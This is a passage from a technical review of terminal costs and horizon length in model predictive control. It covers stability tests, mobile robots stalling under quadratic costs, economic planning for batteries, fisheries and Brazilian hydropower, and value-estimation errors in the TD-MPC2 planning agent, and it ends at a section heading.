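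The local controller is used only to produce F and Ω before the system starts and to supply the extra step in the proof; it never runs. The cost still falls even if the optimiser doesn't find the best plan, as long as it starts each search from the old plan plus the extra step and never returns anything worse.

Chen and Allgöwer tested the scheme on an unstable system with two state variables and one limited input. The cautious formula for Ω gave a tiny region, and a direct numerical search gave one whose bound on F was 28 times larger. They then compared three controllers:

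| Controller | Horizon (time units) | Computing time for 10 time units |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal cost and terminal set | 1.5 | 570 to 859 s |
| Neither | 3.5 | 1,492 to 1,724 s |
| Plan must end exactly at the target | 3.5 | over 5,000 s, and no valid plan from 4 of 6 starts |

The loop was unstable with a horizon of 1.5 and no terminal cost or set. The researchers found by trial and error that 3.5 was the shortest horizon at which the second controller worked. The computing times come from 1990s hardware, but the comparison is still informative because all three controllers used the same optimiser and settings.

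For the guarantee to hold, the model must be exact, nothing may disturb the system, and the planner must be able to find a first plan that ends in Ω. If the horizon is too short to reach Ω from the starting state, the planner has no valid plan. The stage cost must also be lowest at the target, which is often not true of economic objectives.

### Can a longer horizon replace the terminal cost?

In the doubling system it can, because each extra step of lookahead has the same effect as a better one-step weight:

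| Horizon H, with p = 0 | Equivalent one-step weight | Error multiplied each step by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 0.385 |

Planning two steps ahead only stops the error from growing, while planning three steps ahead halves it each time. For most systems nobody can work out a table like this exactly, so researchers looked for a test that needs less information.

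Grüne (2007), in *Analysis and design of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes*, bases a stability test on how low the stage cost can be kept while the system returns to its target. Let ℓ*(x) be the lowest stage cost possible in state x. From every starting state x₀, some sequence of controls must keep the stage cost at step n below C × σⁿ × ℓ*(x₀), with σ less than 1. The stage cost may rise at first, by a factor of up to C, but the bound on it shrinks by a factor of σ at each step.

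Worthmann, in *Estimates on the Prediction Horizon Length in Model Predictive Control*, uses a weaker condition that gives shorter horizons. It requires only that the best total cost over i steps is at most γᵢ × ℓ*(x), where the numbers γᵢ stay below some fixed limit. From them one computes

α_N = 1 − (γ_N − 1) × B / (A − B),

where A is the product of γ₂, γ₃ and so on up to γ_N, B is the product of γ₂ − 1, γ₃ − 1 and so on up to γ_N − 1, and N is the horizon. If α_N is above zero, the closed loop is asymptotically stable, and its long-run cost is at most 1/α_N times the optimal cost.

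For the doubling system, the values of γ are 1, 3, 4, 4.2, 4.231 and 4.235. The formula gives −0.33 at N = 5, which provides no guarantee, and 0.08 at N = 6, which guarantees stability. The test therefore requires six steps, although three are enough to stabilize the system. The performance guarantee is even looser. Its upper bound on the six-step controller's cost is 13 times the optimum, while the actual cost is almost exactly optimal.

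The gap is similar on larger problems. For a linear system with two state variables, Grüne's guarantee requires a horizon of 12 steps, although 5 are enough. For a model of an electrical generator, Worthmann's guarantee requires 32 steps of 0.05 seconds, down from 41 and 51 with two earlier methods.

These tests are loose because they use so little information about the system. Grüne shows that when the best possible bound from the original condition is negative, some system that meets the condition is unstable under the controller. In the system he constructs, the optimal plan from one state begins with a step to the right. That step leads to a mirror image of the first state, where the optimal plan begins with a step to the left. Because the controller replans after every step, it moves between the two states forever and never completes a plan. Replanning trapped the agent in Scherrer's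 corridor in much the same way.

The bounds are more useful as a guide to choosing the stage cost. Grüne compares four cases in which the permitted stage costs add up to the same total, six times the starting cost:

| Initial rise C | Decay factor σ | Guaranteed horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 2.4 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 7 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

A small initial rise helps much more than a fast recovery, because a short horizon includes the high costs at the start of a correction but may leave out the lower costs that follow. In the linear example with a guaranteed horizon of 12, much of the rise came from the penalty on control use. Halving that penalty brought the guaranteed horizon down to 5 steps. Putting four times the usual weight on the last stage cost, a simple kind of terminal cost, brought it to 4, and carrying out two steps before replanning brought it to 3. In the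 third case of the table, the best choice of this weight shortens the guaranteed horizon from 7 to 6, but a weight of 25 lengthens it to 9.

### Most industrial controllers have no terminal cost

A practising engineer might object that few plants have the problem that the classical recipe solves. Worthmann says that designers seldom use terminal conditions in practice, and Chen says that most MPC in wide use has no terminal weight. Chen gives several reasons. A suitable terminal cost is hard to find for a complicated system. A designer who can't estimate the remaining cost will choose a very large weight to be safe, and the terminal cost can then outweigh the stage costs, which express what the plant is supposed to do. The standard conditions also don't consider the length of the horizon, although engineers know from experience that a longer horizon can stabilise a loop.

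This record shows that a terminal cost isn't always necessary, but it is weaker evidence that leaving one out is safe. Engineers tune the horizon and weights until the loop works, and controllers that never worked don't end up in the record. Engineers also have to repeat the tuning when the plant changes. Whether a terminal cost is needed also depends on the plant. In the scalar case, a system that settles by itself needs no terminal cost even at H = 1, while the doubling system needs either a terminal cost or a horizon of at least three.

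Chen considers the long horizons that the theory requires unrealistic for many real-time applications. He proposes a test that compares the first stage cost in the current plan with the lowest stage cost achievable one step beyond the plan's end, where each stage cost pairs a control with the state it leads to. If the later cost is no higher, moving the horizon forward by one step replaces the first cost with one that is no larger, so the planned total can't rise. This test is exact for the one-step scalar problem, so it gives p > 1 for the doubling system, where the classical recipe requires 4.236. A planner can also impose a similar condition as a constraint on each plan. The loop is then stable for as long as the planner can satisfy the constraint, which the designer still has to check.

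*A missing link between nonlinear MPC schemes with guaranteed stability* (Schulze Darup and Cannon, 2015) connects the two approaches. It shows that a terminal set and cost built for the classical recipe can be used to calculate a stabilising horizon for a controller that has neither. A designer can therefore do the difficult design work once, in advance, and run the simpler controller.

### A robot that stops short at every horizon

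In the cases so far, a long enough horizon has made up for a missing terminal cost, but *Quadratic costs do not always work in MPC* (Müller and Worthmann, 2017) describes a common system for which no horizon is long enough. The system is a robot with two driven wheels that can roll forwards and backwards and turn on the spot, but can't slide sideways. Such vehicles are called nonholonomic. The robot must reach a given position and heading. Its controller uses the usual quadratic stage cost, a weighted sum of the squared errors in position and heading and the squared speeds, with no terminal cost or terminal set.

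Suppose the robot faces the right way but stands slightly to one side of its goal. To get there, it must turn a little, drive, turn back and reverse, as a driver does when parallel parking. From some such starting points, the optimal plan is to stand still. The robot carries out the first step of that plan, stays where it is, and then makes the same plan again. A longer horizon doesn't solve this, because every finite horizon has such starting points arbitrarily close to the goal.

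A rough calculation shows why the robot gets stuck. Suppose its sideways error is δ, and it turns by a small angle ε and drives a distance of about ε. This shifts it sideways by about ε², and the quadratic costs of turning and driving also come to about ε². The squared sideways error falls from δ² to about δ² − 2δε², so the total saving over a horizon of length T is at most about 2Tδε². Both the cost and the saving are proportional to ε², so the size of the manoeuvre doesn't affect which is larger. The saving exceeds the cost only if Tδ is greater than some fixed number, and otherwise standing still is best. Doubling the horizon therefore halves the range of errors at which the robot gets stuck, but no finite horizon removes it.

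Increasing the usual terminal weight fails for the same reason. Adding p times the squared sideways error to the objective raises the saving by about 2pδε², but the saving is still less than the cost of moving when δ is small enough. A companion paper, *On quadratic stage costs for mobile robots in model predictive control* (Müller and Worthmann, 2017), reports that the robot fails on any finite horizon, even with an arbitrarily large terminal weight. The same stage cost works with an infinite horizon because the cost of standing still accumulates indefinitely.

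The failure can also be described as a violation of the controllability condition. To remove an error of δ in a fixed time, the robot needs a manoeuvre with ε of about √δ, which costs about δ. The stage cost of standing at that point is only δ². The ratio of the two is 1/δ, which grows without limit as δ shrinks (10 at δ = 0.1, 100 at δ = 0.01), so no set of numbers γᵢ can satisfy the condition. Coron, Grüne and Worthmann (2019), in *Model Predictive Control, Cost Controllability, and Homogeneity*, state the general rule that near the target, the long-run cost must not shrink more slowly than the stage cost. Increasing the terminal weight p can't help, because the true remaining cost is roughly proportional to δ, and p × δ² drops below it once δ is small enough, however large p is.

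Chen and Allgöwer's classical method is also difficult to use here because it starts from a linear approximation at the target, and in that approximation the robot can't correct a sideways error. Researchers have designed terminal sets and costs by hand for particular vehicles, but each new vehicle needs its own.

Other vehicles have the same problem. Rosenfelder, Ebel and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles*, derive a condition under which standing still is the unique best plan from some states near the goal, whatever the horizon. With equal weights on all the errors, these are states where the remaining error points in a direction the vehicle can't move. They show that the condition holds for the two-wheeled robot, a simple model of a car, and the robot towing one or two trailers.

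### Matching the stage cost to the vehicle

If small manoeuvres cost too much relative to the errors they correct, the designer can make them cheaper. Worthmann, Mehrez and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control of Nonholonomic Mobile Robots without Stabilizing Constraints and Costs*, keep the square for the sideways error and use fourth powers for everything else:

x⁴ + y² + θ⁴ + v⁴ + w⁴, each term with its own weight.

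Here x and y are the forward and sideways errors, θ is the heading error, and v and w are the driving and turning speeds. A manoeuvre of size √δ now costs about (√δ)⁴, or δ², the same order as the cost of standing still. The ratio stays bounded as the robot approaches its goal, so a long enough horizon again stabilises it. For one choice of weights and a time step of a quarter of a second, the formula for α_N gives a sufficient horizon of 37 steps, a little over nine seconds.

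They then simulated a robot with that 37-step horizon, starting 10 centimetres to the side of its goal and facing the right way. The robot reached the goal with the tailored cost. With a quadratic cost using the same weights, it came to rest near the goal without reaching it, and its planned cost stopped falling after about 12 steps.

Finding suitable exponents used to take long calculations for each vehicle. Krendelsberger, Krauspenhaar and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Control*, reduce the work to three steps:

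1. Give each direction of motion a whole-number weight according to how intricate a manoeuvre it needs. A direction the vehicle can move in directly gets 1. A direction that requires combining two motions, such as sideways for the robot, gets 2, and harder ones get 3 or more.
2. Describe the vehicle's position in coordinates that separate these directions. A standard algorithm finds them.
3. Choose a number d, and charge each coordinate's error raised to the power d divided by its weight. Charge each speed raised to the power d.

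For the two-wheeled robot, the weights are 1 for driving, 1 for turning and 2 for moving sideways, and d = 4 gives the formula above. Krendelsberger and colleagues prove that, for any time between replans, some finite horizon makes the goal asymptotically stable for starting points near the goal. Their proof also covers vehicles steered by forces and torques, where the controller can't set speeds directly. It doesn't specify how long the horizon must be or how close to the goal the vehicle must start.

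The test case is an articulated vehicle with two bodies connected by a powered joint. Its four directions have weights 1, 1, 2 and 3, so with d = 6 the exponents are 6, 6, 3 and 2. The simulated vehicle started 2 metres behind its goal and 1 metre to the side, and planned 10 seconds ahead. With the tailored cost, its position was within a millimetre of the goal after 52 seconds. With a quadratic cost, using the same weighting coefficients where they applied, it almost stopped after about 20 seconds. At 100 seconds it was still 37 centimetres from the goal, with its heading off by 13 degrees and its joint bent by 34 degrees.

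The comparison covers only one set of coefficients, and the vehicle might have stopped closer to the goal with a different quadratic cost. This failure is much milder than the one in the doubling system, because the vehicle stops away from the goal instead of diverging. It is also harder to fix by tuning. An engineer would first try lengthening the horizon, but that shrinks the zone where the vehicle gets stuck without eliminating it.

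## What goes wrong at the edge of the horizon when the aim is profit or saving?

The robot that stopped short had a goal where its stage cost was lowest, but many planners have no such target. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2023) gives the example of a building's heating system. It is meant to keep the energy bill down, and the best way to run it changes with the weather, the occupants and the price of electricity. Control engineers call this kind of planning economic MPC, because the stage cost measures money instead of distance from a set point. The classical stability recipe therefore doesn't carry over directly.

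Economic problems usually involve a stock of something, such as charge in a battery, water in a reservoir or fish in a lake. Any stock left at step H could still earn money later. If V̂ = 0, the planner gives that stock no value, so it plans to sell as much as it profitably can before the horizon ends.

### One unit in storage

Suppose an owner has one unit of stored energy and can't buy more. The unit would sell for 30 today, 25 tomorrow, 20 the day after, 100 on the fourth day, and 20 on every day after that. The planner looks three days ahead, doesn't discount, and gives a fixed value to a unit still in storage at the end of its plan.

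| Value of a leftover unit | Today | On the fourth day | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | sells at 30 | has nothing to sell | 30 |
| 60 | keeps the unit | sells at 100 | 100 |
| 110 | keeps the unit | keeps the unit | 0 |

A terminal value below 30 gives the first result, and one between 30 and 100 gives the second. Above 100 the planner never sells, as in the waiting problem, because the terminal value is higher than the real price every day.

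The true value of a unit left at the end of today's plan is 100, but it falls to 20 once the high price has passed. If the estimate fell too, the owner would never keep waiting for a price above 100, so the third row results partly from using a fixed estimate.

Because all these plans have the same length, only the difference between the terminal values of a full and an empty store matters. That difference is the price the planner assigns to one more unit. If the store can hold more than one unit, that price is the slope of the terminal value, which usually falls as the store fills.

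### How far ahead a battery has to look

A four-day window would solve the owner's problem without any terminal value. *How long is long enough?* (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact test for whether a window is long enough. The operator solves the problem twice, once requiring the store to end as empty as possible and once as full as possible. If both plans can leave the same amount in store after the immediate decisions are carried out, nothing that happens after the window can make those decisions wrong. In the example, a three-day window fails the test because one plan sells the unit today at 30 and the other keeps it, but with four days both plans keep it.

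Prat and colleagues applied the test to Danish electricity prices from autumn 2024, for operators who commit to 24 hours at a time. The 48-hour window that many studies use was often too short for a battery that takes about half a day to fill or empty, and always far too short for one that takes about two days. The longest window any of their four systems needed was 410 hours, about 17 days.

The best first decision can depend on how much charge the plan requires at the end, however long the horizon. One example is a charged battery that can fill or empty in one period and returns 81 percent of the energy put into it. The price is 30 now, and every later price lies between 24.3 and 30. If the battery must end empty, it is best to sell now, at the highest price, but if it must end full, it is best to keep the charge, because buying it back would cost more than the sale brings in.

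The test also assumes that the price forecast is correct. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) found that the most profitable horizon shortened roughly in proportion as forecast uncertainty grew. A battery operator may therefore need prices for 17 days but have useful forecasts for only a few of them, so the terminal value has to account for the rest.

### The turnpike

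Long plans in economic problems often move to the best steady state, stay near it for most of the plan, and leave it near the end. Economists noticed this in the 1920s and 1930s, and Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow named it in 1958 after the turnpike, an American toll road. If a journey is long enough, they wrote, "it will always pay to get on to the turnpike", even if this adds some distance at either end.

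In *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, Faulwasser and Grüne (2020) say a problem has the turnpike property if, for any distance from the steady state, however small, there is an upper limit on the total time an optimal plan spends farther away than that. The limit must be the same for every starting point and every plan length. Doubling the length of a long plan therefore mostly lengthens its middle.

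One example is a fishery with stock x and fishing rate u, which can't exceed 5. The stock grows at the rate x(5 − x − u), and profit accumulates at the rate 2xu − 2u − x. The best steady state is a stock of 2.75 with a fishing rate of 2.25, which earns 5.125 per unit of time. The optimal plan is to let a smaller stock grow to 2.75 without fishing, or to fish a larger one down to 2.75 at the full rate, and then to hold it there until shortly before the end of the horizon.

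With no terminal value, the optimal plan is to fish at the full rate for the last 0.23 units of time, which runs the stock down to 1.68. This earns 0.93 more than staying at the steady state. Rebuilding the stock afterwards would lose 1.29 in profit, but the plan doesn't include that loss because it comes after the horizon. A large terminal reward for remaining fish has the opposite effect in one variant, where the plans end by letting the stock build up.

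Replanning can hide all of this. If the window is longer than 0.23 and the stock is at 2.75, every plan starts by holding the stock there and ends in overfishing. The planner carries out only the holding part before it plans again, so the overfishing never happens, and anyone who looked only at the fishery would see nothing wrong.

With a shorter window, the planner starts running down the stock immediately. As the window shrinks towards zero, the planner fishes at the full rate whenever the stock is above 1, the level at which the catch just covers the cost of fishing. The stock settles at that level, and the fishery loses 1 per unit of time instead of earning 5.125.

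### The slope decides where the system settles

In optimal control, the adjoint is the marginal value of the state. For the fishery, it is how much the remaining total would improve, per unit of stock, if the stock were slightly larger. In the steady state it is about 1.27. At the end of a plan with no terminal constraint, the adjoint must equal the slope of the terminal value. If the terminal value is zero at every stock level, its slope is also zero, and the gap between 0 and 1.27 makes the plan leave the turnpike.

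The fishery is a special case because its plans reach the steady state exactly. In most problems, plans only get close to it, so the effect of the wrong slope fades towards the start of the plan but still shifts the first action slightly. The planner repeats that shift at every step, and the system settles at the wrong steady state.

Faulwasser and Zanon (2020), in *Primal or Dual Terminal Constraints in Economic MPC?*, compare three ways of ending the plan:

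- A primal terminal constraint requires the last state to be the best steady state.
- With no terminal condition, the adjoint at the end is zero.
- A linear terminal cost has the slope that is correct at the steady state. This fixes the adjoint at the end, so it acts as a dual terminal constraint.

They tested all three on a simulated chemical reactor that turns substance A into product B. The controller sets the flow through the reactor. In the best steady state, the flow is 12, both concentrations are 0.5, and the profit is 6 per step. One more unit of B is worth 200 in this state, because it brings in 24 on the first step and 12 percent of it leaves the reactor at each step. One more unit of A is worth 100, because half of it turns into B before it can flow out.

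The primal constraint needed a horizon of at least seven steps, because some starting states couldn't reach the steady state in fewer. The linear terminal cost worked with a horizon of one step. With no terminal condition, the reactor settled away from the best steady state at every horizon, though each extra step reduced the deviation by about a quarter.

The effect of the slope is easiest to see with a one-step planner. Multiplying both marginal values, 200 and 100, by the same factor gives these results:

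| Slope used, relative to the correct one | Flow settles at | Concentration of B | Profit per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 0.46 | 5.48 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 0.48 | 5.86 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 0.50 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 0.56 | 5.23 |

The planner flushes product out too fast when the slope is too low and holds back too much when it is too high. The system is stable in every row, so a stability test would not reveal the error. Halving the slope cuts profit by only 2 percent, and removing it cuts profit by 9 percent.

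A straight-line value function can be badly wrong far from the steady state, but it works here because only its slope at the point where the system should settle has to be right. The designer can calculate that slope from the steady-state problem, read it off predicted trajectories, or estimate it from plant data. Faulwasser and Zanon prove that the method makes the best steady state stable if the horizon is long enough, but note that nobody has proved it also performs better in general.

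The turnpike also helps to explain why controllers often work well without terminal conditions. Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues prove in *Robust Economic Model Predictive Control without Terminal Conditions* (2019) that, under suitable conditions, such a controller does at least as well on average as the best steady state, apart from an error that vanishes as the horizon grows. Their result also covers systems with bounded disturbances.

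### When no steady state is any good

A battery at a constant charge earns nothing. It saves money only by charging when power is cheap and discharging when power is expensive, so a terminal condition built around a steady state is no help. In September 2026, Msaad and McAllister (2026), in *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients*, proposed building the terminal condition from an existing policy instead. The policy can be mediocre, but it must be quick to simulate. The controller works as follows:

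1. Simulate the policy for H steps from the starting state. The state it reaches is the first centre.
2. Find the cheapest H-step plan that ends within a distance τ of the centre, adding a penalty of ρ for each unit of distance.
3. Carry out the first action.
4. Apply the policy for one step from the end of the plan just made. The result is the new centre. Return to step 2.

If the model is exact, the old plan plus one more step is always a valid new plan, as in the classical stability proof. Each new centre starts from the end of the planner's own plan, so the controller can move away from the policy when doing so saves money.

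The test simulated 24 days at a site with a constant demand of 40 units of energy per half hour and a varying electricity price. The site had a small, efficient battery with a capacity of 2,400 and a large, less efficient one with a capacity of 33,600. The guiding policy used only the large battery, charging it when the price was below 2 and discharging it otherwise. Both MPC controllers planned one day ahead.

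| Controller | Total cost | Above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MPC, no terminal condition | 78,104 | 54.6% |
| Simple rule | 70,532 | 39.6% |
| Policy-guided MPC | 53,245 | 5.4% |
| Optimal plan for all 24 days | 50,527 | |

Standard MPC almost never charged the large battery, which can hold more than two weeks of demand. The site uses 1,920 units a day, and the small battery can supply that on its own when full. Because standard MPC plans one day ahead, extra energy in the large battery would mostly still be there at the end of the plan, where it is given no value.

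Policy-guided MPC planned over the same day and received the same price forecasts, but it also had the rule's threshold of 2, which contains information about which prices are low over the longer run. A badly chosen threshold would presumably help less. The experiment covers only one threshold and one set of prices, with no forecast errors.

Without discounting, the method's average cost per step is guaranteed to exceed the policy's by at most (L − ρ) × τ, or by nothing if ρ is at least L. Here L is the most that one unit of distance can change the policy's long-run cost. The experiment used ρ = 1.5 and τ = 1,680. When the large battery is almost empty and the price is 2 or more, an extra stored unit saves the policy at least 1.9, so L is at least 1.9. The guarantee therefore allows an extra cost of at least 672 per step. The policy cost only about 61 per step, so the guarantee is too loose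 to be useful, and the evidence for these settings comes from the simulation. A larger ρ would make the guarantee useful, but it would also keep the controller closer to the policy.

### Water values in Brazil

Hydropower companies have long put an explicit price on the water left in a reservoir. The water is free, but water released today can't replace expensive fuel later. This price, called the water value, is the future saving from keeping one more unit, so it is the slope of the terminal value. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) describes two ways for a longer-term plan to guide a daily schedule. The plan can set the amount of water that must remain at the end of the day, or it can supply a water value and leave that amount to the daily schedule. These correspond to the primal and dual constraints on the reactor.

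Brazil, which got 58 percent of its electricity from hydropower in 2025, uses water values on a national scale. Planners there use separate long-, medium- and short-term models. *Impact of environmental constraints in hydrothermal energy planning* (Bueno, Diniz and colleagues, 2023) describes the official long-term model, NEWAVE, which plans five years ahead in monthly steps. Its main outputs are "future cost functions", which give the expected cost of running the system later for each level of the reservoirs. The shorter-term models use these functions to calculate how much water to release.

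NEWAVE builds each function from many straight lines, and the slope of each line is a water value, so an error in the slopes passes down the whole chain. If the water value is too low, the system uses too much water. If it is too high, the system burns fuel while the reservoirs stay fuller than they need to be. Bueno and colleagues found that the water values depended strongly on the penalties applied in their model for breaking environmental limits on river flow, so the penalties chosen for a five-year plan can change how much water a dam releases today.

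River flow forecasts have been a larger problem. Brazil's official forecasting model assumes that flows will return to their long-run average, but during the droughts of the past decade they often didn't. In *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts*, Brigatto, Street and Dias Garcia (2026) prove for a simplified system with one reservoir that overestimating future inflows can lower the water value but never raise it, so the planner releases at least as much water now as it would with correct forecasts. The effect is largest in dry periods, because an extra unit of water is worth little in wet ones.

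They then computed two sets of future cost functions from real Brazilian data, one using the official forecasts and one using forecasts corrected for the bias. Everything else was the same. They simulated five years of operation with each set, under the same 2,000 scenarios:

| | Official forecasts | Corrected forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost over five years | R$208 billion | R$29 billion |
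| Scenarios with power cuts | 10.3% | 0.9% |
| Average spot price per MWh | R$311 | R$232 |

With the official forecasts, the system delayed starting its fuel-burning plants. By August of the third year, its reservoirs were lower by about a tenth of their total capacity, and it had to run the most expensive plants in the dry season. Prices were lower at first and then rose sharply when water ran short.

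The sevenfold difference in cost probably overstates the bias's effect in practice. The scenarios came from the corrected forecasting model, so the corrected policy was tested on exactly the conditions it was designed for. Much of the cost also comes from the heavy penalty for power cuts, and the simulated operator had to follow the water values even as the reservoirs emptied. A government committee has repeatedly authorised real operators to run fuel-burning plants that the official model would have left off, which cost consumers more than $3.8 billion in the 2021 drought.

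The historical record is consistent with the same explanation but doesn't prove it. For much of the period since 2014, planned reservoir levels were higher than actual levels, sometimes by a third of total capacity when planning only six months ahead. The plans were furthest off when the inflow forecasts were most optimistic, but other simplifications in the models may have contributed. When heavy rain refilled the reservoirs in 2022 and 2023, operation moved back into line with the plans, although the official forecasting method had not changed.

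## Whose future does a learned value function predict?

Brazil's planners calculated water values on the assumption that rivers carried more water than they really did. A learned value function can rest on a similarly wrong assumption about the agent. It is usually trained to predict what follows when one policy acts, but a planner that acts differently then uses it as V̂. An estimate can be exactly right for the original policy and still lead the planner to a bad decision.

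The clearest example is TD-MPC2, which plans inside a learned world model. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) ran it on 104 simulated control tasks with the same settings for every task. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control.

### How TD-MPC2 plans and learns

TD-MPC2 has five learned parts:

- An encoder turns an observation, such as a robot's joint angles, into a list of numbers called a latent state.
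- A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
- A reward model predicts the stage reward.
- A value network, Q, predicts the discounted total reward from taking a given action in a given latent state and carrying on from there.
- A policy network, π, proposes an action at once, without any search.

No part reconstructs what the robot would see, because the planner needs only rewards and values. At each step it works as follows:

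1. Encode the current observation.
2. Sample 512 action sequences, each three steps long. Take 24 from the policy network and the rest at random around a current best guess.
3. Score each sequence by its three predicted rewards, discounted, plus γ³ times Q at its end.
4. Move the guess towards the 64 best sequences and sample again, for six rounds in all (eight for robots with many controls).
5. Carry out the first action, and keep the rest of the plan as the starting guess for the next step.

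With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward, Q supplies 97 percent of each sequence's score.

The robot's experience goes into a replay buffer, which holds up to a million steps, and the networks train on samples from it. Suppose a sample contains an action, the reward r that followed, and the next latent state z′. The value network's target for that action is

r + γ Q(z′, π(z′)).

The target contains the network's own estimate (in practice, the estimate of a slowly updated copy), which is called bootstrapping. The planner chose the action in the sample, but the next action in the target, π(z′), comes from the policy network. Q therefore learns to predict the return from taking one given action and then following the policy network forever, which the robot never does because the planner chooses every action.

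Using the planner's own choices in the targets would require a search for every training example. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports that TD-MPC2 evaluates its world model 9,216 times for each decision. A training batch contains 256 sequences, so even one search per sequence would take more than two million evaluations.

### An exact value for the wrong policy

If the policy network always picked the action with the highest Q, and Q had no errors of its own, repeated training would bring the estimate to V*. On hard tasks the policy network falls well short of this. The error in the terminal value then has two parts:

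V̂ − V* = (V̂ − V^π) + (V^π − V*)

The first bracket is estimation error, which can be positive or negative. The second is the policy network's shortfall relative to the best policy, so it is always zero or negative.

The shortfall alone can change a decision. Suppose a robot can stay on the floor, which is worth 4 whether the policy network or the planner controls the robot, or step onto a narrow beam that leads to a reward of 10. The policy network usually falls off, so V^π on the beam is only 2, but the planner would get across. With V̂ = V^π, the planner compares 2 with 4 and stays on the floor, giving up 6 even though V̂ is accurate for the policy network.

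If the model and V^π are both exact, a planner that uses V^π may miss opportunities, but it does at least as well as the policy network π from every state. With estimation error, this guarantee no longer holds.

The shortfall is large in practice. Spieler and Behnke ran trained TD-MPC2 agents with the planner and then with the policy network alone. The average score fell from 657 to 367 across eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tracked how much the planner's search improved on the policy network's proposals. The gap kept growing during training for a running humanoid and a running dog, but the policy network nearly matched the planner on a simpler two-legged walker.

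### Errors that the planner never visits

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured the estimation error. They ran TD-MPC2's policy network for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted rewards it collected, and compared the result with the value network's prediction at the starting states. They measured there because bootstrapping passes errors backwards from later states to earlier ones, so the errors accumulate at the start. The prediction was too high on all four tasks:

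| Task | Error | Prediction as a multiple of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand | 15% | 1.2 |
| Dog-Trot | 231% | 3.3 |
| Humanoid slide (walking over slopes) | 746% | 8.5 |
| Humanoid run | 2,159% | 22.6 |

The hopper has 4 controls, and the humanoid, which has two dexterous hands, has 61. On the harder tasks, the error showed no sign of shrinking to zero as training went on.

These percentages compare the prediction with the policy network's return, which is very low on the humanoid tasks. Spieler and Behnke's TD-MPC2 agents scored 136 on the humanoid run with the planner and 8 without it, and 237 and 14 on the slopes, so the planner's scores were about 17 times as high. Some of the "overestimate" may be the planner's advantage, because Q is trained on actions the planner chose and may assign similar values to the policy network's nearby actions. The comparison is rough, since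 the two studies trained separate agents and only one discounted the rewards. But an error of 2,159 percent relative to V^π doesn't mean that V̂ is 22 times the planner's return.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, overestimates tend to correct themselves. The agent goes where the estimate is too high, finds less reward than predicted, and the next round of training lowers the estimate. Lin and colleagues argue that a good planner interrupts this process, and they illustrate it with a world of six states. The following version has the same structure, with numbers filled in. An agent starts on the left or on the right, moves to a junction on that side, and chooses between two end states. The good end is worth 10 and the bad end 2, but V̂ gives the bad end 12. The only other reward is a penalty of 5 on the way from the left junction to the bad end. The planner looks one step ahead and doesn't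 discount:

| Junction | End state | Reward on the way | V̂ | Planner's score | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | good | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Left | bad | −5 | 12 | 7 | −3 |
| Right | good | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Right | bad | 0 | 12 | 12 | 2 |

From the left, the planner's lookahead includes the penalty, so it correctly chooses the good end. It never visits the bad end, so it collects no data that would lower the estimate of 12. When an episode later starts on the right, where no penalty offsets the error, the planner chooses the bad end and loses 8. An agent that went wherever V̂ was highest would have gone to the bad end on its first visit to the left junction and corrected the estimate then.

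In this small world the planner's good decisions only delay the correction, because one start on the right is enough to fix the estimate. Lin and colleagues argue that on real tasks the problem also grows. The policy network trains on wrong values, drifts further from the planner, and ends up assigning high probability to actions that are rare in the buffer. The value network has little data for estimating the value of those actions, and bootstrapping spreads its unreliable estimates to other states.

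They support this with a bound on the performance gap between the planner and the policy network. In the bound, each round of policy improvement multiplies the gap from the previous round by (1 + γ^H)/(1 − γ^H), which is about 66 for H = 3 and γ = 0.99. They acknowledge that the bound is quite loose, and an experiment on the humanoid run is more informative. With a one-step horizon, the value error grew almost linearly for two million steps. With a three-step horizon, it grew faster at first and then slowed down, and the robot ended up performing better.

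### Moving the policy network towards the planner

TD-M(PC)² repairs the mismatch by changing what the policy network learns. In TD-MPC2, the network looks for actions with a high Q and gets a small bonus for randomness. Lin and colleagues add a third term, so that it maximises

Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s).

Here μ is the distribution of actions that the planner produced when it visited state s. The buffer now stores this distribution. The new term penalises actions that the planner would have been unlikely to take. The planner stays the same, and the change takes fewer than ten lines of code. The term switches on only after the value estimates pass a small threshold, because applying it from the start sometimes stopped the agent from learning.

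Lin and colleagues tested the change on 14 locomotion tasks from HumanoidBench, a benchmark that uses a humanoid with hands. After two million steps, the average score was more than double TD-MPC2's, excluding one task whose rewards are on a different scale. The average gain was slight on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Scores improved clearly on three dog tasks but stayed about the same on the humanoid tasks, which use a simpler body without hands. The value error fell sharply on all four tasks in the table of errors.

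Lin and colleagues then tried other strengths for the new term. Cutting β from 1 to 0.05 made little difference on the two tasks they tested. More surprisingly, removing Q from the policy network's training altogether, so that the network only copied the planner, also made little difference. In this system, the policy network seems to serve mainly to supply the next action in the value target, and a copy of the planner does that well.

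They advise against a common alternative, lowering the value of any action that the buffer doesn't contain. They expect this to lower values in general and make the planner avoid new actions, though they didn't test it.

### Holding the planner near the policy network

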